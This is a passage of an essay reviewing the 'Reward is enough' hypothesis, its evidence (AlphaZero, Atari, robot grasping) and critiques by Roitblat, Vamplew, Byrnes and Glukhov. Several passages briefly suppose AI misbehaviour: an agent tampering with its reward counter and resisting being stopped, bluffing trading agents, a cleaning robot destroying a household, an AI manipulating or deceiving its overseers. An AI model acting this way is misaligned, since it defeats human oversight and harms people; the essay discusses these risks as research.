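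"Reward is enough" says the squirrel "must presumably" have these abilities. The "presumably" is needed because a dormouse in the same wood gets fat in autumn and sleeps through the winter, so it has no stores to remember or bluff about. The paper counts an animal's body as part of its environment, so the dormouse does face a different problem from the squirrel. But that means we can't tell what an environment demands by looking only at the wood.

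The second example uses an even simpler reward, +1 for each round pebble collected. At first the agent has to recognise pebbles and pick them up. It can get more by finding its way to pebble beaches, storing what it gathers, and understanding how waves and tides move pebbles. Its own two hands eventually limit how much it can collect, so it does better with tools, vehicles and people it has persuaded to help. When the beaches run low, it can quarry rock and shape new pebbles, invent technology for collecting them, or build a corporation.

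How much the agent should invest in better ways of gathering pebbles depends on how much weight its objective gives to later rewards. Suppose each step lasts a day. The agent can gather 100 pebbles a day from the beach for ever, or it can spend 200 days building a quarry, collecting nothing, and then get 1,000 a day. With a discount factor of 0.99, the beach is worth 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 and the quarry is worth 0.99²⁰⁰ × 1,000 ÷ 0.01, or about 13,400. With a discount factor of 0.98, the beach is worth 5,000 and the quarry only about 880, so the agent should stay on the beach and doesn't need to learn geology or company law. The reward may be innocuous, as Silver and colleagues say, but the agent needs such knowledge only if its objective gives enough weight to distant rewards.

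*Reward is not enough* (2022) connects the hypothesis with Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", an imagined machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The pebble collector is clearly similar, but Silver and colleagues use it only to show that maximising a trivial reward can require intelligence. They don't discuss whether such an agent would be desirable.

### Language and general intelligence

Silver and colleagues apply the hypothesis to several abilities, including perception, imitation and social intelligence. Language is one of the harder cases because it already had a very successful objective, which was to predict the text in a large collection. Training language models this way had led to progress on grammar, summarising and dialogue. The paper cites the work that introduced GPT-3, then among the most capable of these models.

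"Reward is enough" expresses doubt that predicting text would be sufficient for everything people do with language. What people say depends on what they see and do, as when two people carry an awkward object on the stairs. People also speak for a purpose, so a salesperson learns which words sell and a politician learns which words win votes. A miner needs to talk about unstable rock and a farmer about soil, and for both, talking takes time away from work. Above all, people meet situations that no collection of text covers, such as a new disease, and have to work out what to say by trial and error.

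Under the hypothesis, speaking is another kind of action and listening is another kind of observation. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids a loss. One that can say "fetch" to a dog gets an object without walking over to it. An agent might be able to eat only if it can follow directions to food, negotiate for it, or maintain a relationship with someone who grows it. The paper's kitchen robot predicts mess from what people are saying.

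This explains well why an agent among speakers would benefit from learning their language. In each example, though, the dog, the neighbours or the family already understand some language, so it explains less about how a language could begin. Many later language models also learned language mainly by predicting text, and were trained on reward only afterwards. Reward could explain why language is useful to an agent even if the agent learned most of its language another way.

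The last ability in the series is general intelligence, which Silver and colleagues define as being able to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. Researchers often formalise it as an agent's performance across a set of different environments. Silver and colleagues think one reward in one environment can be enough for general intelligence, provided the environment is rich enough. A fruit-eating animal may meet a new tree every day, get injured, or live through a drought, and its life isn't divided into labelled tasks. To stay fed, it has to forage, fight and flee. An artificial agent rewarded only for battery life could likewise have to achieve many different subgoals.

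These subgoals all serve the one reward. The pebble agent may learn to write persuasive letters because they bring in pebbles, and it may then be able to write a good letter of condolence, but it would have no reason to write one unless that also brought in pebbles. So even if the argument works, it only establishes that the agent would have general abilities, and anyone who wanted to use them for other purposes would still have to find a way to do so. Silver and colleagues also expect different rewards and environments to produce different forms of intelligence that may not be comparable, so the resulting agent need not resemble a human being.

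### AlphaZero, Atari and robot grasping

"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, as its main evidence. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, or 0 for a draw in games that allow one. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero wasn't rewarded separately for any of these, but it learned all of them and found new openings as well. In chess, the same algorithm learned about king safety and the mobility of pieces.

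As evidence from Go, Silver and colleagues cite *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, which describes AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. That program began with random moves, played about five million games against itself, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated human champions.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported these results for the more general program:

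| Game | Self-play games in training | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (three days' training) | 60, 0, 40 |

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-player could be both general and strong. But only the algorithm was general. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the network that learned chess had no training in shogi. The programmers also supplied the exact rules, which AlphaZero used to simulate the positions that would follow from its moves. A person who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play 182,500 games, and AlphaZero played about 240 times as many in training. This took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, because a computer can play chess against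 itself very fast. A squirrel has no such simulator, and it can't live through winters at anything like that speed.

AlphaZero supports the hypothesis in a limited environment, since a reward for winning produced abilities that nobody had specified. It also supports the learning conjecture, but only where experience is easy to generate and the rules are known.

Silver and colleagues also cite agents that learned Atari 2600 video games by maximising the score, and picked up aspects of object recognition, navigation and motor control along the way. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) describe Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the system behind this result, as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games. But according to DeepMind (2020), deep reinforcement learning agents consistently failed at four games, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing, until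 its own Agent57. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall require a lot of exploration before an agent does well, much like the office door. These games required the missing abilities, but reward-maximising agents did not acquire them despite years of improvements.

Robot grasping is the only one of the three that took place in the physical world. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. An arm earned 1 if it was holding something above a certain height at the end of an attempt and 0 if it wasn't, with a penalty of 0.05 for each earlier step. The trained system succeeded 96% of the time on objects it had never encountered. It also did things it wasn't directly rewarded for. It separated blocks that were stuck together, knocked over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip, tried again when an object slipped, and followed a ball that rolled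 away.

This took seven robots, about 800 robot hours and more than 580,000 attempts on one task. Random movements would hardly ever have picked anything up, so the researchers wrote a rough grasping routine that succeeded 15–30% of the time and used it to collect the early data. They switched to the learned policy once it succeeded 50% of the time.

Kalashnikov and colleagues also tested how much the details of the objective mattered. They trained simpler versions of the system, which used only the camera image, on the same stored data. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no time penalty, the arm succeeded in 53% of attempts. Lowering the discount factor to 0.7 cut the success rate to 28%, while keeping it at 0.9 and adding a time penalty raised the success rate to 63%. All three versions rewarded picking things up, which requires much the same abilities in each case. So Silver and colleagues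 may be right that many rewards require the same abilities, but the choice among those rewards still makes a large difference to how well an agent learns them.

"Reward is enough" admits that these three examples are all far narrower than the environments natural intelligence faces. The McGill slides describe most environments in reinforcement learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough". The conjecture, however, is about rich environments, such as the natural world in which the squirrel and the pebble collector are supposed to become intelligent.

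### The case against the alternatives

If reward is enough, something else might be enough too. Silver and colleagues consider several candidates, and argue that each leaves something out.

Silver and colleagues argue that prediction can help an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. A system that predicts the weather perfectly doesn't thereby have any reason to take an umbrella. They conclude that prediction "in isolation" can't be enough for intelligence that pursues goals. An agent might still learn nearly everything it knows by predicting what will happen next, and use reward only to decide what to do with that knowledge. "Reward is enough" itself points out that reward-maximising agents can learn by predicting their observations.

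Supervised learning from human data means training a system to reproduce what people did. "Reward is enough" argues that this can't produce a general intelligence able to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, and that even with plenty of data the system may be limited to behaviour people have already shown. The best support for this argument comes from Go. The original AlphaGo learned largely from millions of expert human moves, and AlphaGo Zero, which used none, beat it in every game. Singh thought the result suggested that reinforcement learning could do much better than systems that rely on human expertise, Axios reported at the time in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). But AlphaGo Zero could discover new moves because it could play millions of games, each with a clear winner. Where trials are slow and the outcome is unclear, human data may be the only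 practical place to start.

"Reward is enough" also argues against offline learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of data without acting in the world. The data needed for a new problem may be very rare in old records. For example, a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that can act will find out where its knowledge is wrong and can gather the experience it lacks.

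Results from the grasping robots fit what Silver and colleagues say about interaction. Using only stored data from 580,000 attempts, the robots succeeded 87% of the time. This rose to 96% after the learning policy had made about 28,000 attempts of its own, which added less than 5% to the data. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that acting let the policy quickly correct its over-optimistic guesses. Still, 87% is a high success rate to get from stored data, although earlier versions of the policy had collected some of it, so it wasn't simply a record of other agents' behaviour.

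"Reward is enough" accepts that evolution produced intelligence. It treats reproductive success as one possible reward and natural selection as one way of maximising it. Designers of AI can choose other rewards and other methods. The paper adds that evolution may explain the brain a baby starts with, while learning from an internal reward may explain how it becomes an adult brain. If so, evolution is an instance of the hypothesis. This makes the hypothesis very broad, since any intelligent ability that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce can count in its favour. It also makes it hard to think of an observation of natural intelligence that would count against the hypothesis.

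The comparison is also uneven because Silver and colleagues judge reward by what an ideal maximiser would have to do, using algorithms that may not exist yet, but judge learning from data by the gaps in actual data and how imperfectly systems generalise from it. An ideal imitator with unlimited data would do better than that, and a real reinforcement learning agent may never learn to complete its task. Their arguments are most convincing when both methods are practical ones, and in that case the advantage of reward comes largely from being able to act and see what happens. An alternative title in the McGill slides, "Interaction + Goals are enough", describes this part of the case better.

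### Does the agent want reward?

Some of the paper's wording suggests that agents want reward. "Reward is enough" describes all of an animal's abilities as serving "a singular goal", which is to maximise its reward, and it attributes complex behaviour to "the pursuit of one goal". In the caption to the opening figure, a squirrel "acts so as to maximise its consumption of food".

The central statements are more careful. Intelligence "can be understood as" serving the maximisation of reward, and the squirrel's behaviour "may be understood as" maximising satiation. An observer can describe behaviour this way whatever happens inside the animal. Silver and colleagues say that they won't examine the nature of the agent and that their main hypothesis doesn't depend on it. Their discussion of learning allows for an agent whose policy the algorithm adjusts directly and for one that predicts value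 or plans with a model. As the bin robot example showed, an agent that chooses plans by their predicted reward is a much better candidate for aiming at reward than a policy that never predicts it.

"Reward is enough" addresses this kind of ambiguity in a footnote, which points out that people use the same name for a problem, for the methods of solving it and for the field that studies it. "Mountain climbing", for example, can mean the problem of getting up a mountain, the ropes and pitons, or the pastime. The footnote doesn't mention the climber's motives, which are a separate question. Someone who reaches the summit has solved the problem, even if she went up for the view.

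Another footnote qualifies the idea of a singular goal by allowing the agent's internal reward to differ from the design goal, as long as the designer chose it to serve that goal. It cites the work on evolved rewards by Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg. The thirst penalty in the food-and-water simulations was part of such an internal reward. So "the agent maximises reward" can refer to the score the designer cares about or to a different number that the agent learns from, and the trained agent might aim at neither.

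If rewards based on hunger, survival or reproductive success would all give a squirrel much the same abilities, nobody can tell from those abilities which reward it is maximising. The abilities are even weaker evidence of what it aims at. In general, the less an agent's intelligence depends on the choice of reward, the less we can infer about its motives from that intelligence.

The three kinds of system cited as evidence do give the language of pursuit some support. DQN and the grasping robots both estimate the future reward of their possible actions and choose actions with high estimates. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move together with a value v, its estimate of the final result. When the program searches ahead, it favours moves that lead to high values. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained the network to reduce

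l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and π is the move probabilities that the search produced. The first term makes v a better forecast of the result, the second brings the network's move probabilities p closer to those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. So AlphaZero plays towards a high predicted result, and it is natural to say that it is trying to win. Because winning is the only way to get +1 in these games, we can't tell from its play whether it aims at winning or at reward. These systems also don't show what happens in a policy that doesn't predict results.

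Speaking for himself, Sutton goes further than the paper. He told Hanson that "maybe we are just reward maximisers", only very complicated ones. On his view, a person's apparent goals, such as money, a big car and good relationships, are strategies for getting reward. He also said that people don't know what their rewards are, and that these probably include something for coming to understand the world. The hypothesis neither states nor depends on this view of human motives.

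The pebble story leaves open whether the agent aims at pebbles or at reward. Suppose the +1 comes from a counter on the agent's sack that the agent could turn by hand. Turning it would maximise reward and require few of the abilities on the list, at least until somebody tried to stop the agent. In the story, the agent founds a company and goes on collecting pebbles, so Silver and colleagues are assuming that reward always matches the number of pebbles collected. As long as it does, an agent that aims at pebbles and an agent that aims at the counter need the same abilities, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

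## Objections to the paper in 2021 and 2022

Critics began responding to "Reward is enough" within weeks of its publication in May 2021. Some thought its claim was too empty to be false, while others thought it was plainly false of animals, people or machines. Some objections dispute that maximising a single reward would require intelligence, and others dispute that training on reward could produce an intelligent system. Very few address what goals a trained system would have.

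### Can anyone test the claim?

The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat, writing for TechTalks in July 2021, called the argument circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compared them to the student in a Molière play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Winiger (2021), an AI researcher in Berlin, told CNBC that the view was a "somewhat fringe philosophical position, misleadingly presented as hard science".

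Roitblat also thinks that examples like the squirrel are too easy to find. He borrows a comparison from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Arches that meet always leave triangular spaces between them. In St Mark's in Venice, decoration fills these spaces, and a visitor might suppose that the architect made them for the decoration. Some of an animal's abilities may be by-products in the same way, but someone who assumes that every ability serves a reward can usually think of a reward for these too.

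Silver and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by excluding rewards designed for a single ability and claiming that many simpler rewards would produce the same abilities, which answers the charge of circularity. We can describe memory or perception without mentioning reward, so the claim that an agent needs them to stay fed is not true by definition. It would be false if some agent with no memory fed itself as well as any agent could in a rich environment.

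It is hard to say which environments are rich. Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, points out in *Reward is not enough* that plants have the most biomass of any type of organism, with bacteria a distant second. Biomass is a crude measure of reproductive success, but reproductive success is one of the rewards that Silver and colleagues suggest for the squirrel. An oak in the same wood seems to reproduce successfully without planning or bluffing.

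A defender could answer, as for the dormouse, that a different body creates a different problem, or that an oak might be far from the best that anything with its body could do. Both answers are reasonable, but in practice we would then find out which bodies and habitats require intelligence by checking which animals have it. So excluding made-to-order rewards gives the hypothesis some content, but the hypothesis is still very hard to test in nature. In an artificial world, a researcher could fix the reward, the body and the list of abilities in advance, and then examine the agents that score best.

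Roitblat also argues that reward selects among the things an agent already does and can't create new ones. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. The behaviourist psychologist Skinner trained rats to press levers and pigeons to peck at lit keys, but rats touch levers anyway, and pigeons will peck a lit key in a dark box without any reward. Similarly, AlphaZero received the board position as input and could only output legal moves, so it never had to learn that it was playing a game or that it couldn't stack the stones in a pile.

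This is too strong as it stands. Suppose the office robot has ten basic movements and opening the kitchen door takes a sequence of twenty. The designer supplied only the ten movements, so a robot that learns to open the door has found a sequence that nobody gave it. But there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and if only one works, a robot that picks movements at random has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success on each try. Something has to narrow the search, and in Roitblat's examples the genes or the programmers did.

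Roitblat is wrong to say that Silver and colleagues start from a blank slate. He takes the phrase "tabula rasa" from an earlier paper on AlphaZero, while "Reward is enough" accepts that a newborn gazelle must already know something about lions. He is right that the paper doesn't say how much an artificial learner must know at the start. Unlike the main hypothesis, the learning conjecture depends heavily on that.

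### One number or several

Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors accept that agents maximise reward but deny that the reward should be a single number. Their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, appeared in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in 2022. They propose a vector reward, a list of numbers with one entry for each objective. An animal, for example, would have separate entries for hunger, thirst and pain.

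Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a weighted sum can't pick out every reasonable compromise. Suppose the office robot also has a noisy vacuum cleaner, and the designer cares about cleanliness and quiet. The robot can follow one of three plans each day, and she scores each plan from 0 to 10 on both objectives.

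| Plan for the day | Cleanliness | Quiet | Sum with equal weights | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum all day | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay in the cupboard | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Sweep with a brush | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, vacuuming scores 10w, staying in the cupboard scores 10(1 − w), and sweeping scores 4 whatever the weights. Sweeping beats vacuuming only if w is below 0.4, and it beats the cupboard only if w is above 0.6. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects sweeping. A method that keeps the two scores separate can select sweeping, for instance by choosing the plan whose lower score is highest.

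The weighted sum fails here because sweeping is a rather poor compromise. If sweeping scored 6 on both objectives, equal weights would select it. The result also depends on judging each day separately. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between vacuuming and the cupboard beats sweeping, with an average of 5 on both objectives. The designer would still prefer sweeping if a spotless floor yesterday doesn't make up for a filthy one today.

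The example is a problem for weighted sums, but not for single-number rewards in general. The designer could add up the cleanliness and the quiet over the day and issue one reward in the evening, equal to the lower of the two totals. An agent that maximises this reward will sweep. The drawback is that the reward depends on the whole day rather than just on the latest step, unless the robot's record of its situation includes the running totals.

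Vamplew and colleagues mention lexicographic ordering, in which one objective has absolute priority and the other only breaks ties. Suppose the designer of a cleaning robot puts safety first, and the robot can reduce the risk of an accident by any amount, however small. Then the tiniest reduction must count for more than any amount of cleaning, so no finite weight on safety is large enough for a weighted sum to express this priority. If risk changed only in whole steps and cleanliness ranged from 0 to 100, a weight of 101 would be enough. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, a reward cannot encode goals that involve this kind of incommensurability, or incomparability, where neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good either.

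A vector reward also helps when priorities change. With equal weights, a day of vacuuming and a day in the cupboard both earn 5, so the robot can't tell from the reward which day was quiet. If the staff need silence for a week, a robot that has learned about each objective separately can switch plans almost at once, while one trained only on the sum may have to learn again.

Sutton defended treating reward as a single number in his conversation with Hanson for AIhub in October 2021. He regards a big car and a nice house as strategies for getting reward, and says that people who can't afford both are good at making such trade-offs. When Hanson suggested that rewards have many dimensions, Sutton replied that maybe they do, but that he would keep the single number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could. That is a reasonable way to do research, but being able to choose between a car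 and a house doesn't prove that people compare them on one scale. They might use a rule like the one that picks the sweeping plan.

None of this weakens the reward-is-enough hypothesis much, because it could be true even if an agent cannot achieve some compromises. A robot that could only vacuum or hide might still need to be intelligent to do either well. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward is sufficient for knowledge, learning, imitation and a basic form of language. They think the full range of human language needs more, because a speaker may want to persuade a listener while also keeping her trust. But an agent with one reward also has a reason to keep a listener's trust if it will need her help next month.

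They also look for a single reward in the brain and don't find one. Dopamine, the usual candidate, seems to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got, and an expected reward produces no dopamine. One brain region may compare different goods on a common scale, but their relative values change. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal. Such changes don't require several rewards, though. In the food-and-water simulations of Singh, Lewis and Barto, a single reward function gave different values to different combinations of hunger and thirst.

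Vamplew and colleagues concede that evolution produced animals with many drives even though its only criterion is reproductive fitness, and that an artificial agent with a single reward might likewise construct several rewards inside itself. They doubt that this is a practical way to build an agent, because the agent would have to modify its own structure, while a designer can simply supply the objectives.

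Their case on safety doesn't depend on what is possible in principle. They find it worrying that a paper calling for general intelligence doesn't mention how dangerous its pebble collector could be. They also give a more ordinary example, in which software agents that trade solar power for homeowners might learn to submit bluff bids because bluffing saves money. "Reward is enough" lists bluffing among the abilities that reward may produce, but nobody wants it in this market.

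With separate objectives, people can inspect a trade-off and change it afterwards. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, a system with separate scores for animal safety, human safety and production might detect that it has never had to weigh them in this way. It could then ask someone or shut down. However, several objectives can leave things out just as one can. The office robot could score well on both cleanliness and quiet by locking everybody out of the building. Vamplew and colleagues also admit that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, whatever form its rewards take.

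### Why a songbird needs two rewards

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, published his own "Reward Is Not Enough" in June 2021. He asks the reader to imagine designing the brain of a young songbird that learns during its lifetime from a reward signal. The brain already contains a mechanism that rates how good a song sounds, and the designer has to choose the reward.

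Giving the bird more reward for a better song can stop it from practising, because the bird must also decide how to spend its time, and a bad singer needs the most practice. Suppose song quality runs from 0 to 1, an hour of foraging gives a reward of 0.5, and the bird's song is currently at 0.2. The bird will forage and never learn to sing. If the designer instead sets the reward for practice to 1 minus song quality, the bird gets 0.8 and practises. But each improvement then lowers its reward, so the bird learns to sing worse.

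Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem either. A bird whose song improves by 0.01 an hour ought to keep practising, but it would get very little reward. Byrnes's solution, which he says also evolved in nature, is to send different reward signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for a better song, and the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practising when the song is bad. With the numbers above, the first part receives 0.2 and the second 0.8. Once the song reaches 0.9, the second part receives only 0.1 for practising, and the bird goes foraging.

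A bird rewarded only when it finds a mate could, in theory, learn to practise its song well before then, since good singers find mates. But it would have to discover this connection in a single lifetime, perhaps from a single breeding season. The thirsty agents in the simulations had a similar problem, and a better-chosen reward solved it. Byrnes's example goes further, because the bird needs two conflicting rewards.

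His second example is Ned, a man camping in the Australian outback. Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Suppose a learning rule then adjusts every connection in Ned's brain to make that bad signal less likely in future. He becomes less keen on camping, as intended, but also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling or to recognise a spider when he sees one.

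The brain produces the bad signal itself, partly from what it sees, so a part of the brain that supplies evidence to the reward system can improve the reward by supplying false evidence. This wouldn't happen so easily if the signal came only from bites, since people who ignore spiders get bitten more. Byrnes therefore thinks that brains must train perception on something other than reward, mainly on predicting what the senses will receive next. He also thinks that the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the rewards, do little or no learning, and that several other regions have their own training signals. These parts can conflict, and he gives the example of knowing that a footbridge is safe but turning back anyway.

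Byrnes then asks what "reward" means in the paper's examples from nature. If it means evolutionary fitness, he finds the claim trivial, because everyone agrees that evolution produced intelligence. If it means the signals an animal learns from during its life, he thinks the claim is mostly false, because brains also learn in other ways. He makes the same distinction for AI, where reward might only guide an outer search for a good program, as evolution did for brains, or the program itself might learn from reward as it runs. He expects the second kind of AI, and thinks it will need parts that aren't trained directly to maximise reward.

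Byrnes imagines Silver and colleagues replying that such a system is still a reinforcement learner, just a sophisticated one. He would accept that, but says he didn't get that impression from the paper. "Reward is enough" does allow for additional signals, such as predictions of observations, and its main hypothesis leaves the agent's design open. Byrnes's argument counts against a learner that trains every part on one signal, which Silver and colleagues had not proposed. However, the signals they mention all help the agent predict or plan for a single reward. They don't discuss an agent like the songbird, with two conflicting rewards.

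Byrnes applies the songbird's solution to AI safety, with the example of an advanced AI that is trying to invent a better solar panel. One part of its network designs panels and another chooses what to say to the people in charge. If a single reward trains both, the speaking part may learn to choose words that help the project, including manipulative ones. Byrnes would give the speaking part a separate signal for clear and honest communication, or build it differently, though he says he has no specific plan.

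Byrnes also discusses the risk that, in an AI with differently trained parts, the planning part could undermine the others. Early in training, it isn't competent enough to do so. Later, if all goes well, it understands and endorses the way the AI was built, much as a person is glad that her eyes show what is there rather than what she would like to see. Byrnes calls the period between these stages the "Fraught Valley". He suggests making it as short as possible, for example by having the system learn about accepting correction early and about itself late.

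### Economic man and the rules of the game

Glukhov's February 2022 paper has the broadest scope. He places "Reward is enough" in a tradition that includes Skinner's behaviourism and economic man, the imaginary person who always acts to increase his wealth. He thinks both were useful within limits but failed as general theories of human behaviour.

Glukhov starts with the paper's example of a kitchen robot. Silver and colleagues say that a robot that maximises cleanliness must have the social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov answers that it could instead destroy the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents, and the kitchen would stay clean for ever. This is partly a warning about a badly chosen reward, but it also weakens the paper's argument that earning the reward requires such abilities. Destroying a household would take some perception and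 planning, but no talent for encouraging children.

Glukhov's examples from economics are less damaging. The typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing, or even to lose a little, while the rest of society gets most of the benefit. Criminals often continue although legal work would pay them more over a lifetime. These are problems for a theory that people maximise money, but Silver and colleagues never say that money is the human reward. A defender can reply that innovators also value fulfilment. Glukhov anticipates this reply and objects that nobody can then identify what innovators maximise, so the charge that the hypothesis is empty applies again. Sutton's view that people don't know what their rewards are strengthens that charge, because almost any choice could then fit some unknown reward.

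Glukhov also doubts that people could learn such rewards by trial and error. Someone may start only one or two companies in her life, which is too few to separate skill from luck. He thinks people rely on customs, rules of thumb and commitments instead, and sometimes keep a commitment against the evidence. A learner could partly make up for having so few attempts by generalising from smaller projects or watching other founders, and "Reward is enough" discusses both generalisation and imitation. But that supports the hypothesis only if the customs and commitments raise the person's return, which Glukhov disputes.

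Glukhov goes further and says that reward maximisation can't explain why rules exist, since an agent can sometimes get more reward by breaking them. But when there are other agents around, it can sometimes get more reward by keeping them. Suppose an agent gains 3 units of reward by cheating today, and its neighbours respond by withdrawing help worth 1 unit a day from tomorrow onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost help is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9 units, so the agent should keep the rule. With a discount factor of 0.5, the loss is only 1 unit, so it should cheat. This explains why a far-sighted agent would follow a rule that others already enforce, but not how a group comes to have rules. Glukhov notes that small children make up rules whenever they play together, and that simulations of learning agents were still far from reproducing this.

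His discussion of invention resembles Roitblat's argument about alternatives. One way to send a message over a noisy line is to repeat it. Glukhov writes the benefit of sending it N times as

R(N) ∝ −αf^N − βN

Here f is roughly the chance of an error in one transmission, α is the penalty for an error, and β is the penalty for each of the N times the message is sent. If α is 100, f is 0.1 and β is 1, sending the message once scores −11, twice scores −3 and three times scores −3.1, so twice is best. A learner could find this by trial and error. But engineers invented something better, the block code, which adds a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can repair errors. Changing N can't turn repetition into a block code, and Glukhov concludes that an agent trained on a single reward couldn't invent one.

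He has shown only that an agent can't invent a block code by adjusting N. An agent that could write its own coding programs would have block codes among its options, and could earn more reward by using them. Whether it would ever find one depends on how the learner searches.

Silver and colleagues had said that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because it lets an agent construct and use internal states. Glukhov replies that even Skinner didn't deny that people have internal states, but gave them a secondary role. Sutton told Hanson that his field studies the algorithms inside the mind and doesn't try to reduce the mind to stimuli and responses, though he called this his "weak understanding" of the old controversy.

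Sutton is right about the difference in method, which matters for one classic objection. The linguist Noam Chomsky, whom Roitblat cites, pointed out that a person looking at a painting might say "Dutch", or might equally call it hideous or suggest lunch. Skinner had to suppose that the person had been rewarded in the past for making whichever remark they made in response to some feature of the painting. A reinforcement learner with a value function doesn't need a past reward for each remark. A chess program, for example, gets no reward until the game ends, yet it can estimate that a move it has never played improves its position. But someone who explains speech by reward must still say what the person looking at the painting stands to gain by speaking.

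### Second thoughts from the authors

Doina Precup, one of the paper's four authors, said in TNW's *DeepMind* (2022), a news article published that February, that they wanted to test the idea as a hypothesis and consider it alongside other methods. It was "not clear at all" to her that reinforcement learning would be the only technology that contributed to general intelligence. Her DeepMind colleague Raia Hadsell, the director of robotics, pointed to the difficulty of designing a reward that would lead to general intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suspected that reinforcement learning would have to be combined with other learning algorithms.

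The McGill slides that proposed "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title have no named author and are described only as "based on" Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, so it would be unsafe to treat the suggestion as a correction by any of the four. According to the slides, coming up with the right reward is surprisingly easy under certain circumstances. They cite Abel, Precup and colleagues, who gave efficient methods for finding a reward that expresses a given task when one exists. Such a reward determines what behaviour would score best, but Abel and colleagues leave to future work whether reward can induce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

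The critics, too, mostly did not address whether trained agents aim at reward. Roitblat, Vamplew and colleagues, and Glukhov argue about whether reward can express or explain intelligent behaviour, and about what a learner needs besides reward. Their warnings about pebbles and kitchens concern the behaviour that would earn the most reward, which could be just as dangerous in a system that did not care about reward itself. Byrnes comes closest to discussing motives. The parts of his songbird do not all pursue the same quantity, and he fears that his solar panel AI would care too much about solar panels, which is different from caring about reward.

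Hanson's conversation with Sutton includes another example about motives. In the 1970s, he said, researchers who had trained animals to press a lever for food put a bowl of free food at the back of the cage. The animals ignored it and kept pressing the lever. When the researchers locked the lever, the animals ate a little from the bowl and then went back to check whether the lever worked again.

This resembles the office robot's test with the lever and the second bin. According to Hanson, the animals kept returning to the lever even when they could eat without it. Training may have given them an aim other than the food used to train them. But if understanding the world is itself rewarding, as Sutton replied, the animals may have been pursuing reward all along. Deciding between these explanations requires an independent way to find out what the animals' reward was. The designer of an artificial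 agent knows its reward because she wrote it.

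## Which goals can be written as a reward: results since 2021

Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that a designer can always express what she wants as a numerical reward. For years people debated this mostly with examples. Abel and colleagues made it possible to prove an answer by defining what a task is and what a reward must do to express it.

They imagine a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice can state a task by listing the policies she would accept. She can also rank policies, perhaps marking a few as excellent and a few as disastrous and leaving the rest unranked. Or she can rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. She could say, for example, that reaching the goal safely within thirty steps is acceptable, and so is reaching a halfway point within twenty.

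A reward expresses a list of acceptable policies if every policy on the list earns a higher return from the starting state than every policy off it. In the stricter version that Abel and colleagues mostly use, the policies on the list must also all earn the same return. A reward expresses a ranking if the returns follow Alice's order. The reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The policies are deterministic, the environment has finitely many states, and Alice knows it completely.

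Whether a Markov reward can express a task depends largely on how "task" is defined. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a task is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. The designer can simply reward whatever action the policy takes in each state. Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as a full ranking of policies. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly.

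### Opposite tools in two rooms

Abel and colleagues prove that each of their three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state.

Suppose the office robot carries a brush and a vacuum cleaner. It moves back and forth for ever between the office and the kitchen, whichever tool it uses. The designer wants to try out both tools, so she wants one in the office and the other in the kitchen, and she doesn't mind which way round. If o is the reward for the tool it uses in the office and k the reward for the tool it uses in the kitchen, the return from the office is

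o + γk + γ²o + γ³k + … = (o + γk) / (1 − γ²)

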